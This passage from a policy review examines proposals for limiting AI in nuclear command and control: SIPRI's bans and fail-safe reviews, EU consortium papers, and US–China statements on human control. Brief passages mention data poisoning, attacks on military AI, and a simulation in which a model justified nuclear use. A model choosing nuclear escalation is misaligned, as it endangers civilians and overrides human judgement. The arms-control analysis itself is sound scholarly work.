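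This has the advantage of not requiring a definition of AI. Two governments could agree that they dislike any software that shortens a leader's time to decide, whether or not an engineer would call it AI, and that software for scheduling repairs is harmless. But candour is risky, because a state that says it fears AI-assisted tracking of its submarines tells its rival where to invest. The attribute one side fears most may also be the one the other side most wants. Even a successful exercise would produce a list of concerns that nobody is obliged to act on.

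The proposal for a universal declaration on human control is much closer to what governments already say. France, the United Kingdom and the United States committed to human control in 2022, Pakistan endorsed similar language at a 2024 summit, and the Chinese and American presidents affirmed human control over nuclear use later that year. Su and colleagues would extend a declaration to all nine nuclear-armed states, and possibly to allies that might take part in consultations on nuclear use. They suggest the UN Security Council could endorse national commitments to give them more weight.

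The report describes human control as already an "implicit norm" among the P5. That seems generous, since the report also lists Russia, along with India, Israel and North Korea, among the states without a clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons.

Some non-nuclear-armed states object to the principle of keeping nuclear decisions in human hands. In closed meetings, their officials have said that promising this may make those decisions look legitimate. A US-led declaration on military AI omitted the promise in 2023 after consultations with allies, and Su and colleagues propose that states revisit it.

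Signing a declaration would probably change little about the weapons themselves. If it covered only the launch order, states could still use software to filter the warnings that inform that order, and even a broader declaration would not cover conventional weapons that threaten a rival's nuclear forces.

### Fail-safe reviews and safety standards

A state can check its nuclear systems for dangerous flaws without its rivals' agreement. Su and colleagues cite a 2022 US fail-safe review as an example and argue that any such review should also look at AI model failures and threats to information security. A review team might feed a warning system false data and see whether the officers notice. The nuclear-armed state would appoint the team and decide what to fix.

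States with close nuclear ties could go further and develop common methods for assessing AI risks. The October report compares this with past cooperation on permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right code. Those devices made accidents and unauthorized use less likely without making an arsenal less useful to its owner, so they required little trust between rivals. Better-tested AI systems might have the same advantages.

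The weakness of a national review is that its findings are secret. If the United States fixed a fault in its warning software, China would have no more reason to trust that software unless Washington told it something about the work. Reviewers also look for ways a system could fail to do its job, but would not ask whether the job itself frightens another country.

Under the proposals on testing and safety standards, military regulators could sort AI systems by risk and impose stricter requirements on those closest to nuclear decisions, much as the European Union's AI Act does for civilian products. These requirements could also bind the private contractors that supply nuclear forces. Su and colleagues had suggested in March that like-minded states begin with national testing standards, including simulated attacks on their own systems, and later exchange the results. They also proposed norms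 against data poisoning, which is the deliberate corruption of data that a system learns from or relies on, in cases where safety depends on that data.

AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, may be a place to start, since its members already try to run common algorithms on different military systems. But only two of them have nuclear weapons, and those two are allies, so a common AUKUS standard would not reassure China or Russia. The March paper also notes that non-proliferation obligations restrict what nuclear-armed states can share with others about their weapons.

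The October report also borrows an idea from the civilian world, the shutdown mechanism that major AI companies promised in general terms at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Su and colleagues think a similar mechanism could serve as a fail-safe against unintended use of force. This seems sensible for software that recommends targets, but less obviously safe for an early-warning system, where a shutdown could leave a country partly blind during a crisis. The switch would also be an attractive target for hackers.

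Testing cannot solve every problem that AI creates for nuclear stability. If a state's software for tracking mobile missiles proves reliable in every test, a rival's retaliatory force is less safe than if the software had failed.

### The ban on autonomous nuclear weapons

Su and colleagues recommend that states look for a concrete, easily achievable near-term goal, and suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. They believe no such system is in operation yet, so governments could ban them before any state had deployed systems to dismantle. The idea already has some support. Members of the US Congress introduced a bill in 2023 to bar the use of federal funds to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system, and some non-nuclear-armed states have raised similar concerns at the UN.

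The October report warns that the ban might need to cover every dual-capable platform, meaning any conventional system that can also carry a nuclear weapon. How much the ban would achieve depends on this coverage, because a state could otherwise avoid the ban by calling its vehicle conventional.

Suppose a navy builds a large uncrewed submarine with a payload bay that can hold either sea mines or a nuclear warhead. The submarine steers itself because radio signals barely penetrate seawater, and it can wait off a foreign coast for weeks.

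A narrow ban would apply to the vehicle only when it carried a nuclear warhead. The navy could comply by keeping the warhead ashore and sending the vehicle out with mines. During a crisis, its crews could switch the payload inside a covered dock. If the rival's sonar later detected the vehicle near a naval base, the rival's officers would be unable to tell which payload it was carrying and might assume it was nuclear.

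The broader ban closes that loophole by prohibiting the vehicle from operating autonomously, whatever it carries. The navy would lose a minelayer and perhaps a useful tool for hunting submarines. It would very likely argue that the ban does not apply because the vehicle has no nuclear role.

The ban would then need a definition of "dual-capable". If it means that a warhead would physically fit, the ban could cover most large military drones, and few navies or air forces would accept it. If it means that the owner intends to use a warhead, the owner can deny it. An intermediate test could be based on signs of preparation, such as wiring to arm a warhead, crews trained to load one or nuclear storage at the vehicle's home port, but a foreign government would struggle to see any of these.

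The word "autonomous" is just as difficult to define. If self-navigation is enough, then almost every long-range underwater vehicle is autonomous, and so is a ballistic missile, which nobody steers after launch. The drafters would need a definition that excludes ordinary missiles. One option is to ban only vehicles that can attack without a new order from a person. This would prohibit a submarine programmed to attack if it loses contact with headquarters, but allow one that keeps its warhead locked until it receives a coded message, provided that the message could reach it. The definition deals with the most frightening case, but it would still allow nuclear-armed drones to patrol a rival's coast.

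Elsewhere in the report, Su and colleagues mention a simpler rule, that states should never put nuclear weapons on uncrewed aerial and underwater vehicles or use such vehicles to attack nuclear infrastructure. Because this would ban all nuclear-armed drones, the drafters would not need to decide how autonomous a drone is. States would still need to know whether a dual-capable drone was carrying a nuclear warhead. The ban on attacking nuclear infrastructure would also forbid attacks like Ukraine's on Russian bomber bases, without placing a comparable restriction on Russia, which invaded Ukraine.

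A ban could be useful even without reliable inspection, because it would give officials a reason to cancel programmes and make it harder to train openly for a nuclear mission with drones. But Russia, which has publicly promoted its nuclear-armed underwater drone Poseidon since 2018, would have the most to give up. The ban looks easy to achieve only for countries that are not developing such a weapon. The October report also suggests export controls, but these have a similar limitation. China's restrictions on selling civilian drones for military use, for example, do not affect what China itself builds.

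### Rules of conduct and hotlines

Because states seeking an advantage would resist a broad prohibition, Su and colleagues also propose behavioural arms control. They draw on Soviet–US agreements on incidents at sea and dangerous military activities, and on the 2014 Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which China, France, Russia and the United States have joined. New rules might require an uncrewed vehicle to keep a minimum distance from a nuclear-armed submarine.

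Such rules work best for behaviour that the other side can see. A captain knows when another ship has come too close, and can complain. But one of the report's examples of provocative activity is a plan by Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States to use AI on sonar data to find Chinese submarines. Because the analysis takes place on a computer, China cannot tell when it happens or how well it works. Another example is a Chinese radar satellite, believed to carry AI processors, that took images of a US naval base in Virginia. Other states can track the satellite's orbit but cannot see what its software does. Rules of conduct could therefore regulate the vehicles that collect the data far more easily than the analysis that makes the data dangerous.

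The October report proposes bilateral hotlines for use after incidents that involve AI, and suggests that India and Pakistan might particularly benefit. It cites a US–Russian link for cyber incidents, agreed in 2013, as a precedent. In March, Su and colleagues had also suggested joint data centres and centres for reporting AI incidents.

A dedicated line would have been valuable in the Murmansk scenario if the ally that lost its vehicle could have used it, but a bilateral line between Moscow and Washington would have excluded that ally. A hotline can also be too slow. According to an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds in May 2025 to judge whether an incoming Indian missile carried a nuclear warhead. A telephone call would not have settled the question in time. Governments can still use a hotline to prevent the next launch or to admit that a machine has malfunctioned,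 but only if the other side believes what they say.

### Where states could negotiate

The choice of forum determines who can take part and what the talks can cover. Boulanin and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the First Committee was the only suitable UN forum. It could commission expert groups and draft resolutions. The Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, had produced nothing substantial for two decades.

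In 2025, SIPRI's researchers gave more attention to informal or specialized gatherings, such as the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits and Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament (CEND), a US-launched initiative with officials from more than 40 countries. CEND brings together nuclear-armed states inside and outside the NPT, as well as states without nuclear weapons. It is therefore more inclusive than the P5, which leaves out India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, but Su and colleagues do not expect such a varied group to reach a consensus.

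SIPRI's March paper said that a standalone platform could eventually be a valuable step, but by October Su and colleagues considered a dedicated forum unrealistic because of poor relations, low trust and large differences in technology. They recommended instead that bilateral talks and existing meetings produce ideas that the P5 or a UN body might take up later. This is politically realistic, but it leaves no institution responsible for advancing those ideas.

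Many non-nuclear-armed states are also wary of the subject itself because they suspect that talks on nuclear "risk reduction" make nuclear weapons seem more acceptable and distract from disarmament. Moving the discussion to a military AI summit avoids some of that dispute, but nuclear-armed states are unlikely to discuss their command systems in front of such a large audience.

### Using AI to reduce nuclear risk

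The October report ends its list with possible benefits of AI. Analysts could use it to search large volumes of data for signs of illicit nuclear activity, which would help enforce non-proliferation agreements. Officials and diplomats could learn to recognize AI-generated material, and researchers could study how disinformation affects a nuclear crisis. Private companies would have a role too. Anthropic, for example, has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on a classifier that flags potentially harmful conversations about nuclear topics.

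Other examples have less to do with preventing war. Su and colleagues mention AI that helps maintain US warheads and manufacture Indian missiles, and argue that reliable AI in such functions will support strategic stability. Reliable maintenance lowers the chance of an accident and may reassure a country that its deterrent will work. But cheaper or more accurate missiles could prompt a worried neighbour to build more of its own. Su and colleagues also cite inspection robots at China's Hongyanhe nuclear power plant, which improve civilian safety but have no clear effect on the risk of nuclear war.

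The report presents this as a field for joint action by nuclear-armed states, yet most of its examples are national programmes. Detecting forged videos might be the best candidate for cooperation. India and Pakistan, for example, could both benefit from a shared way to authenticate official messages, without revealing anything about their warheads. They would still have to agree on who runs the system, and a method that detects today's fakes may miss later ones.

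### What changed between 2020 and 2025

Of the 2020 report's proposals, human control has advanced furthest in official policy. By October 2025, five of the nine nuclear-armed states had endorsed some version of it, but in political statements rather than as the legal obligation that Boulanin and colleagues considered. SIPRI was not solely responsible, since the idea was also popular elsewhere and demanded little of governments. States also took up the report's call for more discussion, at the REAIM summits, among the P5 and at the UN General Assembly, which adopted a resolution on military AI in December 2024.

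No-first-use promises and lower alert levels, also proposed in 2020, are not among the options in the October report. The report still describes launch on warning as dangerous when it depends on AI, and suggests that shared recognition of this danger could provide an opening for talks. But it notes that states seem to be holding on to such postures more firmly than before. The policies that made decision times so short have proved harder to discuss than the risk that machines might shorten them.

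Proposals for scientific cooperation became narrower. In 2020, the proposal was for nuclear-armed rivals to solve AI safety problems together. The March 2025 paper begins with standards among like-minded states and leaves wider exchanges for later. The change fits the politics of the period, but rivals are more likely than like-minded states to mistake each other's missile tests for an attack.

The proposed ban also covers different systems. In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues wanted to prohibit fully automated command systems. The October 2025 proposal concerns weapon systems and the vehicles that carry them, although the March paper's red lines could apply to both kinds of system. Of Russia's two best-known cases, the 2020 ban would have covered a fully automated version of the Soviet-built Perimeter system, while the 2025 ban would cover Poseidon. A state could accept the 2025 proposal in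 full, keep nuclear warheads off its drones and still build a computer that orders its ordinary nuclear missiles to launch.

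## The EU consortium's proposals

SIPRI also helps run the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a group of six research institutes that advises the European Union on weapons policy. The other five are the Foundation for Strategic Research in France, the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, the International Affairs Institute in Rome, the European arm of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. In 2010 the Council of the European Union, which represents the member governments, decided to support a network of research centres on weapons of mass destruction. The consortium began managing that network in January 2011.

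The EU funds the consortium's papers, but each has a notice saying that the consortium alone is responsible for its contents and that the paper does not reflect the EU's position. The papers' proposals are advice to European officials, and no government has necessarily agreed to them.

Two papers from 2025 deal with AI. Alice Saltini, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, wrote a brief on AI in nuclear decision-making for one of four seminars on AI and arms control held for the EU and its member states. The consortium published all four briefs in a compendium, *Artificial Intelligence, Non-proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025), which also covers conventional, chemical and biological weapons. Sofia Romansky, of The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, wrote a longer paper on confidence-building measures for military AI in general.

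### From a model's traits to nuclear risk

Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, first distinguishes older AI from deep learning. Cold War command systems used software that followed rules written by engineers, for example to plan launch orders or guide missiles. This software worked well with predictable inputs but badly with anything the rules did not cover. Deep learning, the technique behind chatbots and most image recognition, finds patterns in training data and stores them in up to trillions of adjustable values. It can handle a much wider range of tasks, but she thinks four weaknesses make it unfit for high-stakes nuclear use.

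The first is unreliability. A deep-learning model can "hallucinate", confidently producing an answer with no basis in its data. A vision model may report an object that is not in the image, and in a warning system that object could be a missile. These models rely on statistical regularities, which never match the real world perfectly, so a model can hallucinate even when it is working as designed.

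The second weakness, the opacity of the model's reasoning, makes such errors harder to catch. Saltini writes that engineers can make a model easier to interpret only by giving up some performance. This is a reasonable description of models designed to be transparent, but it fits less well with mechanistic interpretability, which she also mentions. Researchers in that field analyze networks that are already trained, and studying a network does not in itself make it perform worse.

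The third weakness she identifies is that AI systems give hackers new ways in that current defences don't adequately protect against. An attacker can choose when the system fails, which makes an attack more dangerous than a random error.

The fourth, misalignment, means that a model pursues its task in ways its users would reject. The evidence for it is thinner. Saltini relies on the 2024 simulation by Rivera and colleagues, in which a model's stated reason for using nuclear weapons was "I just want to have peace in the world". She acknowledges that the researchers tested the models as released and that further training could probably change this behaviour. A model's behaviour would still be hard to predict in a situation unlike anything in its training.

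These traits also affect what rivals do. Suppose a state installs a vision model that finds enemy movements faster than any analyst. Its rival may respond by learning to deceive the model or break into the network behind it. If the same network serves nuclear warning, a technical weakness gives the rival a reason to tamper with a system that both sides need to keep working. Automation bias, or too little trust in a sound model, may also lead to worse decisions.

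A model trait that is dangerous in one use may be harmless in another. Saltini suggests that hallucinations could even be useful in war games, where strange scenarios give officers practice with the unexpected. She concludes that the risk depends on the combination of the model's characteristics, its function in or near NC3, and the amount of human control and backup around it.

### Thresholds and the earlier moratorium proposal

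Most governments that have taken a position on AI and nuclear weapons have promised human control. Saltini considers this insufficient because the promise is hard to verify and a person in control can still act on a false warning. She therefore wants states to agree on thresholds for integration, meaning limits on how much risk an AI system may add before it is kept out of nuclear decision-making. Her basic principle is that an AI failure should never have catastrophic consequences.

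Saltini's November 2023 proposal was blunter. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) called on the P5 to swiftly impose a moratorium on putting high-risk AI models into NC3, lasting until states had agreed on a comprehensive framework for assessing risk. For less risky models, governments would hold bilateral talks on human control while experts worked out how to guarantee it in practice. Saltini wrote the report for the European Leadership Network (ELN), which has over 300 past, present and future European leaders as members, with funding from the US State Department. The proposal is her own view, which the ELN does not necessarily share.

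The 2023 report drew on confidential discussions among experts from all five states, including two tabletop exercises about a crisis in which one side believes its adversary has AI in its nuclear command system. Many players preferred traditional systems to the AI, even for analysing data. Players were more willing to trust the AI's advice when it matched what they already believed, and younger players trusted it more. So few exercises cannot establish how national leaders would behave. But if leaders follow AI advice mainly when they agree with it, that advice will do little to restrain a leader who already wants to escalate.

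The moratorium is awkwardly circular because the five governments would need at least a rough classification of high-risk models to start it and a complete one to end it. In a separate commentary for the ELN, Saltini proposed a different end point, asking for a halt on neural networks in critical NC3 systems until the technology is "fully explainable". Diplomats could conceivably negotiate a risk framework within a few years, but the technology may never become fully explainable. Under either version, the five states would also have to hold back together, although the 2023 report found that each fears an adversary will adopt advanced models first.

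### How a threshold would sort two systems

Two hypothetical systems both use deep learning. One routes messages across a military network around damaged links. If it fails, the network returns to fixed routes and alerts an operator. The other examines satellite images for missile launches and sends any detection straight into the head of state's summary, without confirmation from a second sensor.

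Both models are opaque and will sometimes be wrong. An error in the routing system might delay a message, while an error in the warning system might convince a leader that an attack is under way. The threshold would therefore allow the routing system and exclude the warning system. This matches the 2023 report, in which Saltini says a glitch may do little harm when AI chooses communication paths but a great deal when it is used in strategic decision-making.

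Now suppose that engineers redesign the warning system so that a radar with its own software has to confirm each detection, officers see the original images, and the network is well protected against intruders. The vision model is the same, but a false detection would probably go no further than the duty officers. In the 2025 brief, Saltini accepts that a vision model with this kind of backup could be beneficial if its hallucination and hacking risks are largely under control. A moratorium on neural networks in critical NC3 would still exclude the model.

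The routing system is also riskier than it first appears. If the fallback fails and the model cuts off a missile submarine during a crisis, commanders may suspect that an enemy has attacked the network. A state therefore has to examine how each system fails and what happens next, rather than simply list functions as safe or unsafe.

The word "never" is also a problem. No engineer can promise that a failure will never lead to catastrophe, and existing warning systems would not pass that test either, since Oko raised its false alarm without any deep learning. Elsewhere in the brief, Saltini says that an AI failure must not lead to miscalculation or "increase the risk of catastrophic outcomes". The word "increase" is more workable because it allows a comparison with the system that the AI would replace. A model that raises fewer false alarms overall but occasionally makes a bizarre mistake might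 be acceptable on that comparison, even though it would fail a strict reading of "never". However, the comparison requires failure rates that are secret and, for real attacks, do not exist.

The threshold would also have to cover systems outside NC3. Intelligence platforms and conventional forces feed information to nuclear commanders, and Saltini warns that errors or false data in those systems could influence nuclear decisions. A rule that broad would affect a large part of a modern military.

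### What Saltini asks of the EU

When Saltini wrote the brief, no international forum was dedicated to AI and nuclear weapons, and she saw an opportunity for the EU to lead the discussion. She suggested that the EU create a task force on the subject and bring its findings to the next summit on military AI. The P5, and later India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, would first have to acknowledge that some uses of AI could lead to nuclear escalation.

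She also wanted the EU to bring AI into the NPT process by drafting a working paper for the 2026 review conference and holding events alongside the official meetings, as Germany did twice in 2024. She argued that states which see AI as a strategic advantage may come to rely more on nuclear weapons, contrary to the treaty's commitment to disarmament.

Her third request is that the EU fund research by specialists into how a failure in each type of AI could lead to nuclear escalation. They would also sort the uses of AI by risk and propose thresholds that the nuclear-weapon states might adopt. In October 2024, General Cotton of US Strategic Command had called for research into much the same problem, including how AI might indirectly affect nuclear decisions.

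Research is the easiest of the three for the EU to do alone, because it needs no nuclear-armed state's permission. European laboratories could feed artificial sensor data to commercial models and measure how often the models report a nonexistent missile. The laboratories could not test a real command system or see what backup it has. A government that knows its own system could apply the results to it in private, but its rivals would not learn what it had found.

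### Lessons from the AI Act

The EU has more experience of regulating AI than of nuclear diplomacy. In *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, Romansky (2025) looks for methods that military negotiators could borrow from the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on civilian AI. She thinks international talks on military AI are stuck partly because diplomats spend so long defining terms.

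The EU started in 2018 with a plan for AI research and ethics. It set up an expert group to develop principles, and in 2020 the European Commission proposed regulating AI according to risk. Negotiations on the law lasted from 2021 to the end of 2023. The law prohibits some uses, such as social scoring, in which a system rates people by their behaviour. High-risk uses, such as safety components in vehicles, must pass an assessment that covers data quality, risk reduction and human oversight. The law requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and leaves spam filters to voluntary codes.

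Romansky proposes that military talks also begin with a comprehensive overview of what could go wrong, then decide which uses to prohibit and which to allow under conditions. In May 2025, no global initiative on military AI worked this way. Applied to nuclear forces, her approach would resemble the risk-based rules that Su and colleagues later suggested, the strictest of which is a ban on software that can launch a missile without a human order. Romansky says little about nuclear forces, but she writes that states are converging on strict rules for AI in NC3 because an error would have such severe consequences.

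Her second measure is to turn general principles into duties for particular people. The AI Act assigns responsibilities to developers, importers and users, and developers must be able to show the authorities how they tested a high-risk product. Rival governments have no common authority to inspect such records, but they could exchange descriptions of the tests that a warning system must pass before it enters service, without revealing the results. Romansky argues that exchanging information can build confidence even without verification. That is plausible for routine matters, but a government deciding whether to trust a rival's warning software would want a way to check that the tests took place.

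Romansky also wants permanent expert groups that include companies, as the EU had when it drafted the Act. She names two existing bodies that come close: a Microsoft-backed roundtable run by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), and the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which she coordinates. The commission, she notes, has no members from industry and no experts from key states. But companies bring their own interests, and she cites research on how they already shape regulation less visibly through the technology they sell.

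The last measure is an international body to collect expertise and spread good practice. UNIDIR could convene its first expert panel, and the body might later support outside audits and methods for testing models. It would probably have no power to punish anyone. No nuclear-armed state is likely to give outside auditors access to its NC3 system, so the body's most realistic product in this area would be a public testing method that such a state could use itself.

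The main objection is that EU members already share laws, courts and institutions, while nuclear rivals share none of these. Romansky replies that EU members also differ in military strength and security concerns, yet still agreed. However, the law they agreed on excludes military AI, where agreement would probably have been hardest.

### What the EU can and cannot do

France has been the EU's only nuclear-armed member since Britain left in 2020, and the French government alone decides how its nuclear command works. It has committed to human control, but Saltini found in 2023 that French official documents barely discuss AI in connection with nuclear weapons. She attributes this to a view that the technology is immature and to a conservative national debate on deterrence. France's main worry was that other nuclear-armed states would rely too heavily on AI. That could give France a reason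 to support common thresholds, provided they did not require it to disclose much about its own systems.

EU members also disagree about nuclear disarmament. Austria, Ireland and Malta have joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, while France rejects that treaty and most of the others belong to NATO, which relies on nuclear deterrence. Member governments that do not want to make nuclear weapons look legitimate could therefore resist an EU paper on keeping humans in control of them. The EU is similarly split over autonomous conventional weapons. Romansky notes that the European Parliament and Austria want a total ban, whereas France emphasizes the importance of AI for strategic autonomy.

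The EU's legal powers are limited too. Defence policy belongs to the member states, and EU treaty law allows them to claim national security exemptions. The AI Act does not cover systems developed exclusively for military purposes, so it would not apply to a French early-warning model unless someone later adapted the model for civilian use.

Supporters of a larger EU role point to its ability to bring governments together. The Netherlands, for instance, helped found the summits on military AI. Romansky also cites the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which Canada, Norway, Austria and South Africa pushed through despite resistance from major military powers. But many countries had mines to give up, while only nine have nuclear weapons, so a nuclear agreement without those nine would leave every relevant system unchanged. Russia is also unlikely to see the EU as a neutral host while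 it supports Ukraine.

Experts seem more confident of the EU's intentions than of its influence. Romansky cites a Finnish Institute of International Affairs study in which 73.2 per cent of stakeholders agreed that the EU was willing to form a coalition to regulate military AI worldwide. Only 50.8 per cent thought it had the capacity to form one with other countries and international organizations.

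Technical standards provide a better argument for EU influence. Private companies do most of the work on advanced AI, and a company that has to document and test its models for the European market may find it easier to do the same everywhere. A military that adapts one of those models would start with a better-documented product. But the company could build a separate military version, and a test designed for recruitment software or cars would not show whether a model can recognize a missile.

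The EU can also attach conditions to its funding. According to Romansky, the rules of the European Defence Fund require meaningful human control in research projects on autonomous weapons. The Commission could ask for similar safeguards in sensors or intelligence software that might feed data to a nuclear command system. This would not affect France's nuclear programme, which France funds itself.

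In 2025 the EU announced far more ambitious plans for developing AI than anything Saltini or Romansky had asked for. In February the European Commission launched an initiative to mobilize €200 billion for AI investment. The €800 billion ReArm Europe plan that followed made faster development of AI and quantum technology one of its main aims. These programmes are meant to help Europe catch up with its competitors, and the military part could create more of the systems that Saltini wants to assess. The NPT offered no early success either. The 2026 review conference failed to agree on a joint text, so even a well-received EU paper could not have put AI into one.

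### The Firebreaks project

*Beyond the Rome Declaration*, a 2026 commentary from the European Leadership Network, argues that nuclear-armed states bear the main responsibility for AI in nuclear operations because they control the arsenals, doctrines and command systems. It recommends adapting existing tools such as hotlines and fail-safe reviews.

The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* project aims to produce a more detailed list of measures for those states. The ELN is working on it with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the Arms Control Association, a US group. The Carnegie Corporation of New York is funding the project. The partners believe human control is necessary but cannot prevent every kind of accident, and they call earlier recommendations "tentative and scattershot".

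They plan to gather specialists in AI and nuclear operations to draw up a menu of specific policies, then test these in tabletop exercises for the United States. Experts on other nuclear-armed states will then judge whether the same measures could work there, with the ELN recruiting participants through its European network. Starting with the United States makes sense because it publishes the most about its nuclear forces. However, a safeguard designed for a president who decides alone may not suit a country where several leaders have to agree. In its project description, the ELN promises the menu but lists no publications.

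## United States–China talks on AI and nuclear weapons

The only official language the United States and China share on AI and nuclear weapons is one sentence from November 2024. In 2026 they added a general dialogue on AI and planned a channel for reporting incidents. According to the US Treasury secretary, their presidents also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI. The 2026 announcements on AI do not mention nuclear command systems. The most detailed ideas for protecting those systems come from American and Chinese experts who cannot commit their governments.

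### The shared sentence of 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Lonergan (2026) writes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that they agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control at the US National Security Council, recalls in the ChinaTalk discussion that both governments published the same sentence in their official summaries of the meeting. He considers this a win by the standards of US–China arms control, but adds, "I wouldn't call it an agreement".

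American officials had worked towards such a statement for about two years. The idea was new even in Washington when Chris McGuire suggested in mid-2021 that the United States promise not to use AI for nuclear decisions, and Defense Department officials found it strange. He thinks the promise got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review partly because the officials had more important issues to argue about.

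The sentence agreed with China covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the review also covers the steps that inform it. The agreement came a few months after China had suspended strategic stability talks with the United States, which suggests that neither side gave up much by agreeing to it. McGuire still values it because China is rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy.

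### Two accounts of each summit

Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In Beijing they endorsed a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compares the two governments' readouts and concludes that they meant different things by the phrase. Washington used it to present a package of deals, while Beijing presented it as a doctrine. Both uses are broader than strategic stability in the nuclear sense. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University, for example, argues in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that the Taiwan question bears directly on strategic stability.

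The AI dialogue grew out of meetings between economic officials. Before the September summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. US officials there proposed a dialogue through which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Lonergan quotes Bessent as wanting to move "from opaque to more transparency".

Trump and Xi then met at the White House on 24 September. On 25 September, the White House announced a dialogue and an incident channel, and the Chinese State Council confirmed both on 26 September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the Chinese text alongside it.

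Bessent described the plans in more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also mentioned a direct channel through which the two countries could alert each other to serious incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, presented this as the launch of the dialogue, although the White House had already called it "established" in September. Neither government appears to have announced a formal first session since. According to the fact sheet, the "next exchange" would take place by November, which The Korea Times thought probably referred to the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen.

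That meeting took place on 19 November, the same day as the two presidents' joint declaration with Vladimir Putin. Bessent gave the American account on CNBC television the next day, according to the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, published in The Straits Times. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, published the Chinese account from the state news agency Xinhua. The American texts use "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred name for AI.

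| Subject | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Date of the next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Human control, September | Absent from the announcement of the dialogue and channel | "AI must be kept under human control" |
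| Human control, Shenzhen | SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Bessent) | The two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (Xi) |

The White House claimed that Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text does not contain it. The difference may be only a matter of branding, but it could cause trouble if the two sides disagree about whether an incident qualifies for the channel, since a government could deny that an old machine-learning program in a radar station is superintelligence. Translation adds another ambiguity because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". According to Global Times, Xi spoke in Shenzhen of AI's "safety risks", but the version that Rediff (2026) published has "security risks".

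The accounts differ more on human control. In September the principle appeared in the Chinese readout. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that Trump, by contrast, had said before the summit that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China wanted the same. In November the American side described a specific military commitment by both presidents. The Chinese account reports that Xi called for human control of AI in general but does not mention military decisions. The two versions are compatible, but a Chinese diplomat could later point out that Xinhua reported no such commitment.

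Bessent's phrasing also leaves the scope open. In an interview, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then ruled out autonomy only for "major military actions". The first phrase could apply to a routine choice of radar targets, but the second probably could not. Eight days later, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Bessent also mentioned detailed discussions on nuclear non-proliferation, according to Report's *Trump and Xi agree to restrict AI use in military operations* (2026), but apparently did not connect them with AI.

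### What the commitments leave out

The commitments are clearest on the final decision to launch. The 2024 sentence covers it directly, and a nuclear strike is certainly a major military action as Bessent used the term.

The 2024 United States–China consensus does not cover early warning, so a president who retaliated because of a software error would not violate it. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* welcomes the consensus, which it describes as nonbinding, but argues that it draws attention away from this problem.

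Bessent's broader phrase might cover the officers who assess a warning, if both governments count an assessment as a military decision. Xi's formula covers everything in principle but assigns no specific duty to anyone.

All of these statements permit decision-support systems as long as a person chooses among the options. Neither government has promised to show its leaders the options the software discarded or to let a second team check the ranking.

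Cyber operations against NC3 are the most serious omission. An AI agent could disable a communications relay without deciding to use nuclear weapons, and if the damage is small, the operation may not count as a major military action either. Yet the relay's owner may fear an imminent first strike. The incident channel could be useful then, but InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted in September that the two governments had not specified which incidents would justify its use or what information they would share. The White House gave no starting date for the channel.

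Lonergan thinks it is more useful to judge the dialogue and channel as confidence-building measures than as arms control, because they have no enforcement or verification mechanisms. By that standard, vague wording is less damaging, since the aim is to help the two governments understand each other. But officials would still need to know what the channel is for if they wanted to use it in an emergency.

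### The Brookings–Tsinghua proposals

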